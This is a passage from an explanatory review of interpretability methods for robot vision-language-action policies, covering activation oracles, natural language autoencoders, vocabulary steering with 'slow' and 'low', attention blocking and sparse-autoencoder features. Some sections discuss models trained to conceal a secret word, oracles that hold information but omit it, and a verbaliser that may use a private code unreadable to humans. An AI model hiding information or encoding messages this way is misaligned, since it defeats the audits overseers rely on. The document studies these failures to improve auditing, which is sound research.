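The method barely depends on the word "stripes". The pictures define the concept, and the calculation would be identical if the researcher had called the folder "A". For a concept like shear force, sensor readings can replace the pictures. But somebody has to think of the concept in advance, and people usually think of concepts they have words for. A researcher who took a list of concepts from the players in Reed and colleagues' catching study would have probed for the highest point of the ball's flight and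 probably never tested the angle of gaze.

A probe can also succeed without detecting anything the network learned. In one test by Ye and colleagues, simple classifiers predicted properties of a text from a few features. They were right 85% of the time using features from an autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, and 80% of the time using the feed-forward activations of a network with random weights, so much of the information was evidently available from the input before any training. A probe for contact force needs the same comparison with an untrained network.

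### Models that put activations into words

The newest methods use a language model to describe activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. The prompt to an oracle contains some placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the system changes the vector *h* at each placeholder by adding the activation *v* to be explained, scaled to the same length:

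*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

The oracle then answers in text. It learned to do this from about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the activation. Both the question and the answer are therefore in words, and the training covers only information that somebody could write down.

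A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* in place of a word and produces a short English description *z*. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and has to produce the activation again. Training minimises the average squared difference between the two:

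‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. For the verbaliser, the system samples several descriptions of the same activation and makes those with smaller errors more likely in future. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means that it is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

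In a sparse autoencoder, the code between the two halves is a list of numbers. In an NLA it is English text, which is the reconstructor's only source of information about *h*. The formula doesn't require this text to be readable, so the English has to come from other parts of the training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point in a text. They then used a penalty to keep the verbaliser close to the style of the summaries. In early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

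An NLA could in principle describe a force, since English text can contain numbers and units. But its training begins with summaries of written passages, which give it little practice at reporting measurements. The training also scales every activation to length one before the verbaliser describes it, which would erase any quantity that a network represented by the activation's length.

### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

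The descriptions contain many false claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. They had a language model split each description into single claims and compare these with the text that produced the activation. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description gave three wrong names.

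Yet the descriptions were informative. A second judge, which saw only the description, correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the real continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time. For example, the names in the description of the singer are made up, but a reader can still tell that the passage is about somebody's real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had noticed the same pattern. They recommend looking for themes that recur over several tokens and distrusting details.

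More training doesn't solve the problem of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller models and found that a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with reconstruction quality. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started an NLA's training with deliberately false descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normally trained one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. They suggest that a few correct fragments may account for most of the reconstruction, since even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. They used one small model and relatively little data, but their result makes it hard to treat a good reconstruction as evidence that a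 description is true.

Denamganaï proves that it cannot be, with an argument that doesn't depend on the model. Suppose that a verbaliser swaps two words, such as "tighten" and "loosen", in every description. Call this swap σ, so that the description *z* becomes σ(*z*). If the reconstructor undoes the swap before it does anything else, its output is the same as before:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(*z*))) = AR(*z*)

Every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who reads the descriptions now learns the opposite of the truth, so the scores can't rule this out. Actual NLAs seem to use fairly ordinary English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two NLAs, though the code didn't explain why readers had trouble with the descriptions.

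That trouble appeared when readers had to choose between similar accounts. Denamganaï made plausible false accounts of a conversation by altering one or two claims in a true one. A language model reader then ranked the accounts using either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. On a scale where 0 is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, rankings based on the descriptions scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, compared with 92% to 100% for rankings based on the conversation. Readers did much better with the descriptions when they only had to identify which conversation an account belonged to.

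Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying a state from explaining it. They imagine a description that lists typical trigger words for a state, such as "sorry", and adds that the state represents a decision to put bad news gently. If the trigger words are enough for the reconstructor, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a false one that leads to a nearby activation, would hardly change the score. They contrast this with an experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found a "Texas" feature that was active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". Unlike a reconstruction score, this experiment could have shown that the label "Texas" was wrong.

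Lek and colleagues identify another gap, which is that training can fail to reward a description for partial information. Suppose an activation represents movement up, down, left or right, each equally likely and encoded as a unit vector in that direction. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But left and right average to zero, so the best single guess has the same expected squared error as it would without any description, and the verbaliser gets no reward for the word "horizontal". Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it use the description to remove the noise. Partial information then helps, because it rules out some of the possibilities the noise leaves open. Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as before, and false claims increased less during training.

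### What oracles leave out

An activation oracle can also omit information that is present. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained language models to give hints about a secret word without ever using it, then trained oracles on these models' activations. In the clearest condition, oracles trained on a model with the same secret word were the worst at naming it, although one would expect them to be especially good at it. They named the word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret and 94% for one trained on an ordinary model. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer.

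Denamganaï reports a similar gap for a fact about the model's own processing. Some prompts contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the researcher also ran the model without the hint to see whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A linear probe recovered the result of this test from the activation. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and neither an oracle nor the logit lens did much better. The fact is easy to state in English, so a lack of words can't explain the gap. For a quantity that has no everyday word, its absence from a description would be even weaker evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

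Users have little way of telling when an oracle is wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the method's problems, and its improved training raised the oracles' capabilities only marginally. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) notes that the answers come with no measure of confidence. Its best remedy, if an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, is to have the oracle score each one. This makes the oracle more reliable, but it brings back the main limitation of a probe, since somebody has to think of the right answer first.

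### Why researchers still use words

Researchers developed these methods for language models, where they have had successes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for a cause in the training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with responses still in the original language. Nobody had suspected this, so it is hard to see which probe they would have trained to discover it.

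Editing the descriptions can also have predictable effects. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the descriptions mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to Claude's activation. About half of the time, the line then ended in a word that fitted the mouse. In a more systematic test, Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations as in the analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to the verbaliser. Its descriptions named the expected word, such as "queen", 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. A verbaliser that only made up plausible text would not produce this result.

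Karvonen and colleagues' oracle matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks, which included finding a secret word and noticing that training had made a model give risky financial advice. It needed only a question for each task, while the earlier methods had to be tuned separately. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took ten hours on a single high-end processor. NLAs use more compute, at roughly 500 tokens of text for each activation, so they can't be run on everything a model processes. But they save human labour, which is scarcer than compute when a model has millions of features.

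Claims in words are also easy to check, at least when they concern the input. Researchers found that most NLA claims are false by comparing them with the text. Claims about the model's internal processing are harder to test and usually require an intervention, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. With a graph of an unnamed feature, someone has to interpret the graph before there is a claim to check.

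These advantages depend partly on the model under study. Oracles and NLAs start as copies of that model, so they already use much the same internal representations and can produce sentences. A copy of an action expert couldn't produce sentences, because an action expert has no text output. The vision-language backbone of a robot policy falls between a language model and an action expert, because training on movements has changed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that even a language model may hold information it cannot put into words, though they say this hasn't hindered their audits so far.

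## How far do words go in explaining a robot policy?

Häon and colleagues found words inside two vision-language-action policies, even though one might expect training on robot movements to erase most of them. They then used those words to change how a robot moved. Their study is the strongest case so far that words explain something about motor control.

### Words that survive robot training

The researchers used the projection that Geva and colleagues developed for language models, which ranks the whole vocabulary for each value vector. They preferred it to a sparse autoencoder because it needs no training data, and robot recordings are scarce.

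The researchers randomly drew ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers of PaliGemma, a vision-language model. They also drew ten per layer from π0, a robot policy trained from PaliGemma and the predecessor of π0.5. As in Geva and colleagues' study, they counted a pattern only if at least 4 of a vector's top 30 tokens shared it. They then separated patterns of meaning from superficial ones, such as words that begin with the same three letters. In π0, the top tokens of one layer 15 vector included "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and those of one layer 18 vector included given names such as "javier" and "jorge".

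Such patterns were about as common in the policy as in PaliGemma, although the policy's training had rewarded only robot actions. People find some patterns even in random lists, so comparing the two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

Häon and colleagues also counted action tokens, the vocabulary items that stand for movements, among each vector's top 100 tokens. These were most common in the final layer but made up at least a few percent in every layer of both π0 and OpenVLA. The researchers conclude that these policies don't first work out the task and then switch to working out the movement. The count supports a slightly weaker claim, that vectors favouring action tokens exist at every depth. Finding out whether the early ones affect the movement requires steering.

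### Steering with "fast" and "up"

To steer, Häon and colleagues chose a group *S* of value vectors *vᵢ* with similar top tokens and replaced their strengths *mᵢ*, which normally depend on the input, with a constant α. This adds the following to the residual stream:

Δ = Σ (α − *mᵢ*) *vᵢ*, summed over the vectors in *S*

If a "slow" vector has a strength of 0.5 at some moment and α is 10, the layer adds an extra 9.5 times that vector. The policy's weights stay the same.

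For the main simulation test, the researchers hand-picked OpenVLA vectors whose top tokens suggested "fast" or "slow". They activated groups of 10 or 20 vectors at strengths between 2 and 20, running each of the ten long tasks in the LIBERO benchmark (LIBERO-Long, or LIBERO-10) ten times. The average difference in distance moved was 27.73% in favour of "fast", and it reached 148.54% in the most extreme setting. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, which is negligible in at least one setting and very large in others. Distance is also an imperfect measure of speed, because an arm that misses a cup and tries again also travels further.

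An algorithm chose the vectors for "up". It represented each vector by a weighted average of its top five tokens, grouped similar vectors and picked the group closest to the word "up". Most of the token lists contained little except variants of that word, though one included "Down" and another "left". Activating groups drawn from the whole network moved the arm by 0.098 on average along the measured axis. Groups from the second half of the network moved it by 0.086, and groups from the first half by only 0.007. The vectors that influence movement most therefore seem to lie in the later layers, close to where the network chooses its action tokens.

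### "Low" and "slow" on a real arm

The physical tests used a UR5, an industrial robot arm, and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as tokens. This robot was new to the model, so Häon and colleagues first fine-tuned it on their own recordings. The arm carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height in 75 recordings, and a toy seal to a plate at one of three speeds in another 120. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so the model couldn't have learned from these recordings which movements people call "low" or "slow".

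The researchers then activated six vectors for each word, with ten rollouts per condition. "Low" produced the lowest paths and "slow" the smallest steps, while the results for "high" and "fast" were much like those of the unsteered policy. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may represent its ordinary movement as high and fast. Some vectors may also stand for height in general rather than high or low specifically, since the word list for one "low" vector alternated between "low" and "high", and the list for one "high" vector also included "low".

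Six random vectors changed the movement very little, which suggests that the choice of words mattered, but the researchers used the same six throughout, so the control tested only one random sample. They also report that steering worked better than adding words to the instruction. But their modified instructions were strings like "slow safe place seal on blue plate", unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. A policy might respond better to instructions more like those it was fine-tuned on.

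In the speed test, the robot executed only the unsteered actions. At each step, the researchers computed what each version of the policy would do, so that every version faced the same situations. This makes the predicted step sizes easy to compare, but it leaves out the consequences of moving slowly. The height test was closed-loop, meaning the robot carried out the steered movements.

### What "slow" leaves out

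A single number can describe height or speed, and the steering showed only that a word can shift that number in one direction. The "slow" group wasn't purely about speed, because Häon and colleagues had searched for the keywords "slow" and "safe", and three of the six vectors they chose were about safety. The "fast" group also included two vectors about risk.

Some of these vectors may also affect the arm without later layers using the concept. One "slow" vector had four action tokens among its top ten, and one "fast" vector had two. Activating such a vector directly raises the scores of particular movements. The label would still be informative, because training would have tied the word to those movements, but it would describe a direct effect on certain outputs more than a general idea of slowness. Häon and colleagues could test this by removing the part of each vector that favours action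 tokens and steering with what remains.

The researchers themselves warn that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". *TempoVLA* (2026), which describes an adjustable-speed policy, shows how the first can turn into the second. At a quarter of normal speed, the policy's movements shrank almost to nothing and it became more sensitive to ambiguous images, so it hesitated or stalled. Jin and colleagues saw a similar failure when they ran OpenVLA on imperfect copies of its own activations. The arm nearly stopped, so the camera image stayed the same and nothing in the new input prompted the policy to start moving again. A test that executes only unsteered movements can't reveal this failure.

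The speed of careful movement also varies over time. *TempoVLA* recommends moving quickly through free space and slowly near contact, and choosing the speed by phase worked better than any fixed speed. Häon and colleagues held each vector at a constant strength, so their "slow" vector doesn't specify when to brake. An engineer could switch the vectors on just before contact, but would need to detect that moment from something other than the word "slow".

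Words in the instruction have similar limits. *TempoBridge* (2026) reports tests of π0.5 with instructions containing "quickly" or "slowly", sometimes with a different tempo for each half of the task. The policy completed 93.6% of the tasks but scored only 52.6% for tempo. Adding a control method raised the tempo score to 89.7% with almost no loss in task success. π0.5 can evidently move at the requested tempo, but often doesn't when given only the word.

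### When the output is not a token

Projection made sense in these experiments because OpenVLA and π0-FAST both select movements by scoring action tokens against words in a shared vocabulary.

The action expert of π0.5 has no token vocabulary. Its last step produces a velocity for each coordinate of the planned movement instead of token scores. The vision-language backbone's unembedding can't be applied to the expert's activations, because they have 1,024 entries and the backbone's have 2,048. Someone could train a translation between the two, but the resulting tokens would depend on the translation as well as on the action expert.

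A robot policy's activations can also be projected onto actions instead of words. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes an "action lens", which works like the logit lens but passes activations from earlier layers through the operations the model uses to output actions. This produces a provisional movement in seven action coordinates. A researcher can compare these movements for two instructions, layer by layer, and see where they begin to differ without having to name the difference.

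The backbone of π0.5 still has a vocabulary, so a researcher can project its value vectors onto it. But the action expert reads the backbone only through its attention layers, so the backbone's final output and token scores don't affect the movement. A value vector can affect the arm only by changing what the action expert reads from the backbone's later layers. The vector's top tokens show what it would contribute to a sentence, which may have little to do with its effect on the arm.

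Jin and colleagues tried Häon and colleagues' method on this architecture. They placed red and yellow chips in front of a real robot arm and gave a fine-tuned π0.5 the instruction "Approach the chips." They then activated six backbone vectors whose top tokens suggested red (such as "crimson" and "scarlet") or yellow (such as "gold" and "amber"), using the same coefficient of 10 and ten rollouts per condition. They scored each rollout by subtracting the arm's closest distance to the red chips from its closest distance to the yellow ones. Steering did not consistently shift the arm toward the chosen colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

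This result doesn't directly contradict the original study, because choosing between two objects is a different problem from moving lower or slower, and the best coefficient for π0-FAST may be wrong for π0.5. The two studies also disagree less about instructions than they seem to, because "approach the red chips" was an instruction from Jin and colleagues' task, whereas "low place penguin in basket" was new to the policy that received it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a value vector's top tokens predict its effect when a separate action expert produces the movement.

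*Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) found an even clearer split between words and movement in G0.5, a policy that produces both a written plan and a movement. The researchers edited the activations that a vocabulary-based lens reads, mainly to swap which hand the policy should use. The edit flipped 88% of the written plans, but the arm's movement did not change to match. An engineer who checked only the plan would have concluded that the edit worked. The study covers one model and 120 observations, and larger edits might still have changed the movement. It also didn't test whether the lens could predict the arm's movement, which is possible even if editing what the lens reads has no effect on it.

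### How the instruction reaches the arm

If the vocabulary inside a policy has limited control over the arm, the words of the instruction must still enter somewhere. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, looked for the route by blocking attention, the operation through which one position in a transformer reads from another. They either stopped text and image positions from reading each other while the network processed its input, or stopped the positions that produce the movement from reading the text or the images. Each success rate for π0.5 below comes from 200 rollouts:

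| What the researchers blocked | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Movement reading text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Movement reading images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Text and images reading each other | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Text and images reading each other, and movement reading text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

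In three of the four suites, the action expert of π0.5 hardly needs direct access to the instruction. Hiding the instruction from it did lower success on LIBERO-10, but mostly because this also hid the start marker and the line break. Success was 57.5% when researchers hid only those two items and 86.0% when they hid only the words. The instruction affects the robot's actions mainly through the image positions, which take in information from it earlier and pass it to the action expert.

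The last row of the table is the most revealing because the instruction there cannot affect the robot's movement. π0.5 still completed 71.5% of the LIBERO-10 tasks, presumably because the scene usually shows which task to do. Success fell to 10.5% in LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks start from the same arrangement of objects. That is about what a policy would score by attempting the same task every time. So π0.5 does use the instruction when the scene doesn't show which task to do.

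Blocking attention also puts a network in states it never encountered in training. On LIBERO-10, blocking the exchange between text and images reduced success to zero, but blocking an additional route brought it back to 71.5%. The text positions may have carried misleading values once they could no longer attend to the images. As Shi and colleagues say, their results show what the policy needs under this particular intervention, so a success rate of zero doesn't measure how much information a route normally carries.

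OpenVLA behaves differently. Blocking the action tokens' access to the text cut its success to zero in all four suites, and blocking their access to the images cut it to between 1% and 44%. Blocking the text also hid the fixed question that surrounds every instruction, so we can't tell how much the instruction itself contributed. Shi and colleagues also found that in π0.5 the text representations changed most during robot training, while OpenVLA largely preserved its text representations and reorganised the visual ones. A word label from the original vision-language model may therefore be less reliable in π0.5.

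Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested which words in an instruction matter. They took 10,000 moments from LIBERO-10 demonstrations and altered the instruction in one of five ways: a synonym, a more general term ("fruit" for "apple"), a reversed direction, an object absent from the scene, or no text. They then used *activation patching*, running the policy on the altered instruction but replacing one layer's activation with the one from the original instruction. If this changes the error in the predicted movement, the layer carries information about the alteration that affects the movement.

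Reversing direction words had especially strong effects in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a policy from NVIDIA. Naming an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T it mattered about as much as replacing the noun with a synonym. This seems to fit Häon and colleagues' success with words like "up" and "low". However, Wulff and Cangelosi reversed words in phrases such as "the left plate", which describe where an object is rather than how to move. Changing "left" to "right" also gives the policy another plate to go to, which naming an absent object does not. Even a policy that understood every noun might still perform the familiar task when the named object was missing.

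Patching every layer is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi mostly estimated the effects from gradients and checked some layers exactly. The estimates agreed closely with the exact results for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates even had the wrong sign. Mapping where π0.5 processes language therefore requires the exact method. The researchers also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so their results show that a word changed the movement, but not whether the change was correct.

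Other tests make language look more important. *Colosseum V2* (2026) reports that when π0.5 controlled a two-armed robot, paraphrasing the instructions cut its success rate by 63.6% relative to normal. Removing the instructions cut it by 72.2%, and replacing them with random English words cut it by 91.2%. The policy therefore doesn't rely only on the scene, but it doesn't fully understand its instructions either, since a paraphrase leaves the task unchanged. It seems to depend partly on the exact wording it saw in training. The success rate of another policy, ACT, barely changed under any of these conditions, probably because ACT ignored the instructions.

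### Knowing the task and handling the object

A policy can follow an instruction and still handle the object badly. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026) build an argument on this distinction in *Position: Vision-Language-Action Models Cannot Be Verified to Perform Physical Reasoning*. They divide what a policy needs into *semantic mapping*, which works out what the objects are and what the instruction asks for, and *physical action decision*, which chooses a movement that suits the mass, friction and geometry of the objects. If *z*ₛ stands for the semantic information and *z*ₚ for the physical circumstances, they argue that current designs assume

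π(*a* | *z*ₛ, *z*ₚ) ≈ π(*a* | *z*ₛ)

where π(*a* | …) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a*. In words, once the policy knows what the task is, the physical circumstances make little difference to what it should do. For two identical-looking cups, one empty and one full, this is false. "Lift the cup" means the same for both, but the full one needs a firmer grip.

Success rates can't show whether a policy has learned this. It may succeed because it adapts to the cup's weight, or because it recognises the task and repeats a movement that suits most cups in the training data. A dropped cup also counts as the same failure whether the robot misjudged its weight or misunderstood the instruction. Chen, Manchester and Chen add that an object missing from the robot recordings may still appear in the web data used to train the backbone, so success with "new" objects doesn't show where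 the ability came from. Shi and colleagues found that π0.5 completed most LIBERO-10 tasks without access to the instruction, so a high score there may not even require mapping words to goals.

The paper goes too far when it claims that a backbone trained on still images and text cannot, in principle, encode physical properties such as mass and friction. Appearance is often a good guide to weight, as with steel and foam. Robot training then adds recordings of people adjusting their movements to the objects they handled, and some of that information may reach the backbone. But the argument about success rates doesn't depend on this claim.

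Chen, Manchester and Chen propose experiments that vary one component while holding the other fixed. A researcher could keep the instruction and the type of object the same but change its friction or weight, or keep the scene the same and change the wording. They also suggest instructions such as "pick up the heavier cup", because weight has a name but the camera can't see it. The researcher would score separately whether the robot chose the right cup and whether it lifted the cup safely.

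Steering experiments could use the same design. Suppose a group of "careful" vectors makes an arm slow down. A researcher could give the robot two cups that look alike, one empty and one full, let it feel the weight through its joints, and compare its movements with and without steering. If steering slows both lifts by the same amount and leaves the grip unchanged, "careful" describes a change of speed. If the grip also tightens more for the full cup, the vectors affect how the policy responds to weight, which the researcher would need force measurements to detect.

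## How can features of movement be found without naming them first?

Häon and colleagues found their "slow" and "low" vectors by searching for those words. The same search would probably miss a variable that tracks how well a gripper is aligned with a cup, because few tokens come close to describing that. A sparse autoencoder finds features without using words, but it can return tens of thousands of them, and testing each one in closed-loop rollouts would take far too long. Researchers therefore need a way to choose which unnamed features to test.

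### Sorting features by when they are active

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained autoencoders on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5. Its developers had fine-tuned one version on LIBERO and the other on DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robot arms in many different places. At each time step, the researchers averaged the activations of all tokens into one vector, so each feature had a single strength per step. They then described each feature by four numbers, which anyone can calculate without knowing what the feature stands for:

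- *Episode coverage*, *c*, is the number of episodes in which the feature is active at least once, divided by the number of all episodes.
- *Mean onset count*, *ō*, is how often the feature switches on in an episode. It switches on when its strength exceeds 0.1 and off only when the strength returns to zero.
- *Mean activation magnitude*, *ā*, is the feature's highest strength in an episode.
- *Relative run length*, *ℓ*, is the number of active steps divided by the number of onsets and by the length of the episode.

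The last three are averages over the episodes in which the feature is active. Suppose a feature has the strengths 0, 0.3, 0.05, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 in an episode of ten steps. It switches on twice and is active for five steps, since the dip to 0.05 doesn't switch it off. Its peak is 0.6. Its average run is 5 / 2 = 2.5 steps, so its relative run length is 2.5 / 10 = 0.25.

The researchers labelled 30 features by hand, half of them as *general* (active at the same kind of event in many episodes) and half as *memorised* (tied to a particular episode or scene). They used these to fit a formula, which for LIBERO is

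P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89*ō* + 1.80*c* + 0.52*ā* − 0.36*ℓ*)

where σ converts any number into a probability. If the feature in the example behaved this way in every episode, the sum would be 1.60 and the probability 83%.

The formula classed nearly all features as memorised. The share was 97.4% across the layers of π0.5's backbone in the LIBERO version and 89.2% in the DROID version, and 99.6% for OpenVLA. The researchers trust the comparison between models more than the percentages themselves. That comparison suggests that more varied training data produces more general features.

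A feature labelled "memorised" can still be interpretable. Swann and colleagues count a feature as interpretable if the timing of its activity consistently matches a sensorimotor event or visual state that a person can identify, both within an episode and across episodes. A feature that is active throughout one particular kitchen scene meets this criterion, as did 95 of 120 randomly sampled features. People usually interpret a language model's features by looking for a pattern in the texts that activate them. Here they look at moments in a recorded movement, and they have to recognise what is happening but don't need a word that fits it exactly.

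The formula also misclassifies some features. One feature was active in 73% of LIBERO episodes, always during the first 20 steps, when the arm is in its starting position. That position is common to all the scenes, so the feature is general. But because it switches on only once per episode, the formula gives it a 27% chance of being general. A feature with one onset per episode can reach 50% only if it is active in nearly every episode with a peak close to 1. The formula therefore underrates features for events that happen once per task, such as the final release.

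Some of the features classed as general were informative. Feature 128 was active when the gripper was above an object and about to grasp it, and its strength rose as the object moved to the centre of the wrist camera's image. Amplifying it in three tasks made the arm hover above the object instead of picking it up. Feature 1902 was active while the arm carried something, and its strength rose almost linearly on the way to the destination. Amplifying it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight there empty-handed, once knocking into the basket at the destination. Closeness to the destination fits both the rise and the effect better than the natural label, "carrying". Many other features with equally clear timing had weak or unpredictable effects. All of these tests took place in simulation.

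### Did averaging hide the general features?

Ahmed and colleagues dispute that most features are memorised, and attribute that conclusion to averaging over tokens and naming features by hand. π0.5's backbone processes roughly 790 tokens at each step, nearly all of them image patches. A direction that is strong at only one token shrinks to about a thousandth of that strength in the average, so a detail about the gripper could be lost among the background patches.

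Ahmed and colleagues encode every token separately and keep a feature's name only if it also fits episodes that were not used to choose it. In OpenVLA, they tested 14 motion concepts by holding one feature at a high value. For 12 of them, the share of steps with the named motion rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. These features evidently work across episodes. But the two teams count different things. Ahmed and colleagues look for features that fit a fixed list of concepts, while Swann and colleagues classify every active feature in the dictionary, so thousands of memorised features could exist alongside many reusable ones.

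Swann and colleagues tried autoencoders that kept the text tokens separate and averaged only within each camera image. They found the results promising but generally harder to interpret. Averaging is also a problem for anyone who wants to intervene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that an autoencoder has to process tokens separately to preserve a policy's actions.

Statistics of this kind can also describe what a feature is useful for. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) kept the four numbers and added three that relate a feature to later movement. One is the share of variation in the next stretch of movement that the feature's current strength explains. They use the scores to separate *reactive* features, which follow the current situation, from *predictive* ones, which carry information about what comes next. A feature can score highly on prediction even when nobody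 knows what it represents. However, their final classifier, too, learned from examples that people had checked by hand.

### Starting from the arm's path

Jin and colleagues begin with the movement and look at features only afterwards. Their method has four stages.

A program first reduces each rollout to a few *waypoints*, the smallest set of points for which straight lines between neighbouring points stay close to the arm's real path. If an arm moves straight down to a cup, back up and then sideways to a shelf, the waypoints are the start, the bottom, the top and the end. Most LIBERO rollouts had about four, and the long tasks had six or seven. The program uses only the position of the hand, so the waypoints don't show whether a cup slips while the arm continues on its path.

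The next stage groups similar waypoints from different rollouts of the same task into events. Position alone can't distinguish a grasp from a release that happens nearby, so each waypoint also includes a summary of the camera images around it, the state of the gripper and how far the rollout has progressed. The researchers discard any group that occurs in fewer than half of a task's rollouts, which leaves 35 to 61 events for each policy in each LIBERO suite.

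They then check whether a feature's strength changes at these events. Around each waypoint they take a window of 11 steps and compare the feature's strengths with three templates: a pulse that peaks at the waypoint, a step up and a step down. The pulse has the value 1 − |δ|/6 at δ steps from the waypoint. The step up is −1 before the waypoint and +1 from the waypoint onwards, and the step down is the reverse. The researchers subtract each template's mean and scale it to length one, which gives the weights below. The strengths are an invented example of a feature that switches on as a gripper closes:

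| Steps from waypoint | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's strength | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Step-up weight | −0.330 | −0.330 | −0.330 | −0.330 | −0.330 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Pulse weight | −0.428 | −0.240 | −0.051 | 0.137 | 0.325 | 0.514 | 0.325 | 0.137 | −0.051 | −0.240 | −0.428 |

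A score is the sum of each strength multiplied by the weight below it. The trace matches a step up, which scores 1 × (−0.330) + 6 × 2 × 0.275 = 2.97. The pulse scores only 0.84, and the step down scores −2.97, which the method sets to zero.

A feature that stays at 10 throughout the window scores zero on all three templates, because each template's weights add up to zero. It is far more active than the feature in the table, so a ranking by average activity would put it first. Jin and colleagues tested two such rankings, one by average strength near events and one over the whole task, as well as a random selection. For the event-aligned ranking, they average a feature's template scores over rollouts and then over all events in a suite, so a feature that changes moderately at many events can rank above one that responds strongly to a single event.

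In the final stage, they suppress one feature at a time in new rollouts. If *z* is the autoencoder's code for the activation *h*, and *z*′ is the same code with the chosen feature set to zero, the policy continues with

*h*′ = *h* + Dec(*z*′) − Dec(*z*)

where Dec is the decoder. Only the chosen feature's contribution disappears. Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place.

### What suppressing the features did

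These are the changes in success rate, in percentage points. For π0.5, the ranges cover the four layers that the researchers tested in each part:

| Part of the policy | Event-aligned | Active near events | Active throughout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, backbone | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

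The OpenVLA result is the best evidence for the method. The event-aligned ranking shared only about 5% of its top features with the activity rankings, and suppressing its top features did more than four times as much damage as suppressing theirs. So the timing of a feature's changes helped predict whether this policy depended on it, without anyone having to say what the feature meant.

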